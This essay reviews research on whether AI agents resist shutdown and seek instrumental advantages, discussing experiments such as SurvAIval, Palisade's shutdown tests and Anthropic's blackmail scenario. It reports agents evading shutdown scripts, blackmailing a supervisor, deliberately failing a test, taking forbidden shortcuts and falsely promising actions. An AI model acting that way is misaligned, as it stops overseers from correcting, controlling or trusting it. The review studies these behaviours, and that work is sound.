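In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated human gives an AI agent a decision about the agent itself. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent finds that its dose checks are faulty, and reporting the fault will get it deactivated. The agent acts through simulated tools, so the researchers could compare what it wrote with what it did. They tested 15 models from six developers in 142 scenarios, producing nearly 7,000 conversations.

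Agents argued against the necessary step, put it off or blocked it in 26.4% of conversations. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases the step never happened, and often nothing in the conversation showed this. In 35% of them, the agent promised to take the step and then didn't.

The overall rate combines very different behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, almost as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Haiku intervened to stop the step in only 4% of the cases counted in that rate (about 2% of all its conversations), compared with 46% for Gemini (about 29% of all its conversations). In 43% of its counted cases, Haiku handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues classed this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, but many people would want an agent to check with them before an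 irreversible step.

The researchers also changed one feature at a time in twelve of the scenarios. Agents blocked the step in 24% of conversations when it meant permanent deletion, and in 12% when it meant only a restricted mode. When something else could do the agent's work, the share of conversations in which agents resisted and cited their task fell from 12% to about 6%. Instrumental convergence predicts this fall, since an agent has less reason to stay on if the task will get done anyway. But the share in which agents resisted and cited their own fate stayed at about 10%.

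Four further comparisons used the same decision but varied who would be worse off as a result. The percentages show how often agents failed to do what the human needed.

| What the agent should do | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts honestly, to train a lie detector | 21% if the detector will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or an employee |
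| Answer a knowledge test honestly | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% if it doesn't |
| Leave a service that doesn't qualify off a protected list | 51% if the service is the agent | 64% if it is an ordinary tool |

The knowledge test is the hardest result to explain as an effort to complete the task, because failing on purpose doesn't help with the test. The protected list suggests that some of the other results may simply reflect models' tendency to avoid switching off anything that seems useful.

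Models may also have been playing along with what they took to be a test. Zhang and colleagues could read the private reasoning of three models, and two of them called the situation a test in at least 95% of conversations. Those two still resisted in 29% and 48% of conversations, and telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of resistance only from 68% to 60%. The researchers concluded that awareness of the test was probably not the main cause. That seems right, but a model that suspects a test may also think that nothing real is at stake. The researchers thought the reasoning of one of the two, Qwen3.8-27B, looked more like playing an assigned role than protecting itself.

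### When a shortcut is useful

In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested usefulness more directly. They gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, a cloud service will slow down unless a team covers a budget shortfall. The agent can reduce the team's usage and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without approval. In another job, the shortcut is to disable the controls that are about to end a training run.

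Each job came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. The totals and differences that the researchers report give the following counts, out of 210 runs per version:

| Version | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| The same, under observation | 6 |
| The same, with a vague policy instead of a ban | 14 |
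| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Critical, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 |

In the two versions that allowed the shortcut, which give the cleanest comparison, agents took it 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, while dramatic language about the stakes had almost none. If the agents had been acting out a film plot, we would expect the dramatic language to matter more than the blocked route. An audit confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took the shortcut to get the job done, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the official route first.

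The behaviour was rare, however. It occurred in 5.1% of all runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. When GPT-5.5 found the official route blocked in the budget job, it reported the remaining shortfall and left the job unfinished, whereas another model, GLM-5.1, moved the credits. The tendency was fairly easy to reduce. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the official route blocked, but in only four of 18 when they were reminded of the policy. The number also fell to four when they had an approved way to report the obstacle.

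Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't establish convergence across final goals. The shortcuts differ from task to task, and several have little to do with survival. The experiment supports the idea that agents sometimes choose a means because it serves the task, but convergence also requires the same few means to serve most tasks.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

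Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how thirteen models solved maths problems one at a time and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched them off. Some models got round the script and carried on. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

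Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the user added that this instruction took priority over any other. Palisade varied the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions.

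Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suspected that the models didn't know which instruction came first. With colleagues at Google DeepMind, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so even stopping to read a file was a failure. The model complied in:

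- 7% of runs when nobody had mentioned a shutdown beforehand
- 84% when the user had told it to allow one
- 100% when the user also explained that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, and that it should keep asking for problems
- 100% when the user added that the model would be wiped and replaced

With the last two sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Gemini's reasoning supported the diagnosis of confusion. In 89% of the cases where it was warned and still failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One researcher compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the real challenge was to get around the voice.

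Palisade replied that unclear instructions and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation", and its own clearer prompts had not removed the resistance entirely. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than their own, but didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, which could matter for a system that runs millions of times a day.

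In a final check, the researchers moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This is evidence against a survival drive, as the researchers said, but instrumental convergence also predicts compliance from an agent that has finished its only task.

A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the models probably do recognise that staying on would help, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow convergence, in which a model protects the task it has just received, from general convergence, in which training leaves a model disposed to protect itself whatever its instructions. The researcher thought that narrow convergence and a habit of following instructions were enough to explain the results. The critic answered that the theory of instrumental convergence had only ever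 been about the narrow kind.

The critic seems right about the theory, since Omohundro's chess machine has a reason to stay on only because it has chess to play. But if one sentence from a user can outweigh that reason, the experiment only weakly supports the claim that agents will act on it. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task, and that nothing seriously harmful would have happened if a model had kept going. In a real emergency, an urgent request to stop would itself be evidence that continuing was dangerous, but that would help only if the agent's goals gave it a reason to avoid the danger.

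### Blackmail and borrowed plots

In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other companies behaved similarly in scenarios of this kind.

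One variation fits poorly with the instrumental explanation. The researchers gave the models no goal of their own and told them that the replacement had exactly the same priorities, yet most still resorted to blackmail. Instrumental convergence predicts much less resistance when a successor will do the same work. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, and such doubts would give even a purely instrumental reasoner some reason to resist. Others immediately declared that self-preservation was critical.

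That sounds like a line from science fiction, and in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model drew on such stories. On their account, its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat and didn't cover an agent with tools, so it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI characters usually behave. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

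This is good evidence for imitation. An agent that imitates a villain can still do real damage if it has access to real tools. However, a tendency learned from stories should depend on which stories a model has read, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to hold regardless of its training data.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested also makes these results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite the original study's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said the situation was a test. Obviously artificial tests may therefore understate the tendency to blackmail. But the study did not assign these beliefs at random, and a model already inclined to blackmail may be more likely to treat the scenario as real.

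*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, including this one. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the behaviour but has serious weaknesses, especially in how well artificial settings predict real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in simulations, some newer models still secretly undermined work they objected to. The researchers were looking for such failures, and they warned against treating the rates as typical.

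Some models also protect one another. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers found that Gemini 3 Flash would disable the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a friendly history. Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict this, since another model's survival need not help with the task. Fortune also reports a Google DeepMind finding that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the researchers who found that models protect each other, said that their prompts contained no such language. If so, pressure to complete a goal explains self-preserving sabotage better than it explains protecting other models.

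### Following one model through training

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of behaviour but tests only what models write. Its 76 tasks concern behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second model judges whether each answer contains that kind of reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. There is some reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for achieving an objective.

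Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the benchmark on 16 saved versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The rate was 25% after the model learned from example answers and 38% after it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. It reached 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. In a preliminary test of a larger version, the rate fell from 36% before reinforcement learning to 22% after it.

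So reinforcement learning doesn't steadily increase such reasoning, at least when it rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Writing about how to avoid shutdown doesn't help a model solve a maths problem. Training on long tasks, where more access could help, might have a different effect.

The measurements are also rough. Two judge models agreed on about 69% of answers on average, and on only about 55% when the rate was at its peak. The researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), which could distort the results for a model that is learning to reason at length. A model that writes less about evading shutdown may still evade it when it has the tools.

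### How far training changes the tendency

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training the behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three kinds of dilemma. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

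Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a person facing a temptation but never faces one itself, worked equally well on the dilemmas and better in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost stopped blackmailing but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and didn't carry over to more realistic tests.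 Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so both results could be correct. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier small model, acted covertly in 15% of the cases where it resisted and intervened directly in 13%. For Haiku 5.5, these figures were 3% and 4%, but it was among the models that resisted most often. Training may have changed how the model resists more than whether it does, although the two models also differ in other ways.

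A newer model can also be worse than the one before it. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a check the company already had at an earlier stage, an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that alignment doesn't automatically improve with each version, but not of power-seeking in particular, since a model might deceive people or exceed its authority just to finish a task.

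These results support Turner's argument that danger depends on how a system chooses between plans, as well as on which plans would work. Blackmail was as likely to work after Claude's training as before, but the model stopped choosing it. In the jobs with a blocked official route, the alignment tax was as high as it could be, because no honest plan could succeed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 still stayed honest every time and left the job unfinished. But an unfinished budget job is a small sacrifice, and the experiments don't establish whether a model would give up something it had spent months working towards.

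### Ability, tendency and lasting goals

Tests of ability measure what a system can do when its instructions call for it. In one such test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network. The ability to copy itself to another machine and stay there would matter more for a system's survival. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of this ability from 2025, with conflicting results, and models have become much more capable since. Even an agent that can copy itself when asked might never do so otherwise.

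A tendency is how often a system does something when it could do otherwise, and it depends on the situation. The rates of 26.4% and 5.1% come from situations that researchers designed to be tempting, so they aren't estimates for everyday use. If one conversation in 10,000 gave an agent a decision about its own shutdown, then at the higher rate agents would resist in about 26 of every million conversations. Any one user would rarely encounter this, but it would happen often across a company's billion users.

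Evidence of a stable long-term goal would have to be stronger still. The agent would have to work towards the same end in unrelated tasks, as an inner optimiser with its own aim might, keep doing so when its instructions changed, and give up success at those tasks to achieve it. Failing a knowledge test to avoid deletion meets the last condition, but it is one scenario, and a reaction to a threat need not reflect a lasting aim. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records a two-week pause in some training after one of the 2026 disclosures of agents leaving their test environments, but these agents may have been trying only to complete their assigned tasks.

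The critic on LessWrong thought the danger might not require a lasting goal. A model could receive a new goal in every session and work out each time that staying switched on and gaining resources would help it achieve that goal. The DeepMind researcher was more hopeful about such a model, because if people can set its goal in plain language, they can also set limits that take priority over the goal.

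Another commenter guessed that a general instruction to obey the user's intentions wouldn't have stopped the shutdown resistance, and that the user would have to mention shutdown explicitly. The researcher agreed, but thought this was because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. Either way, people can't rely on naming each forbidden behaviour in advance, because they won't think of them all.
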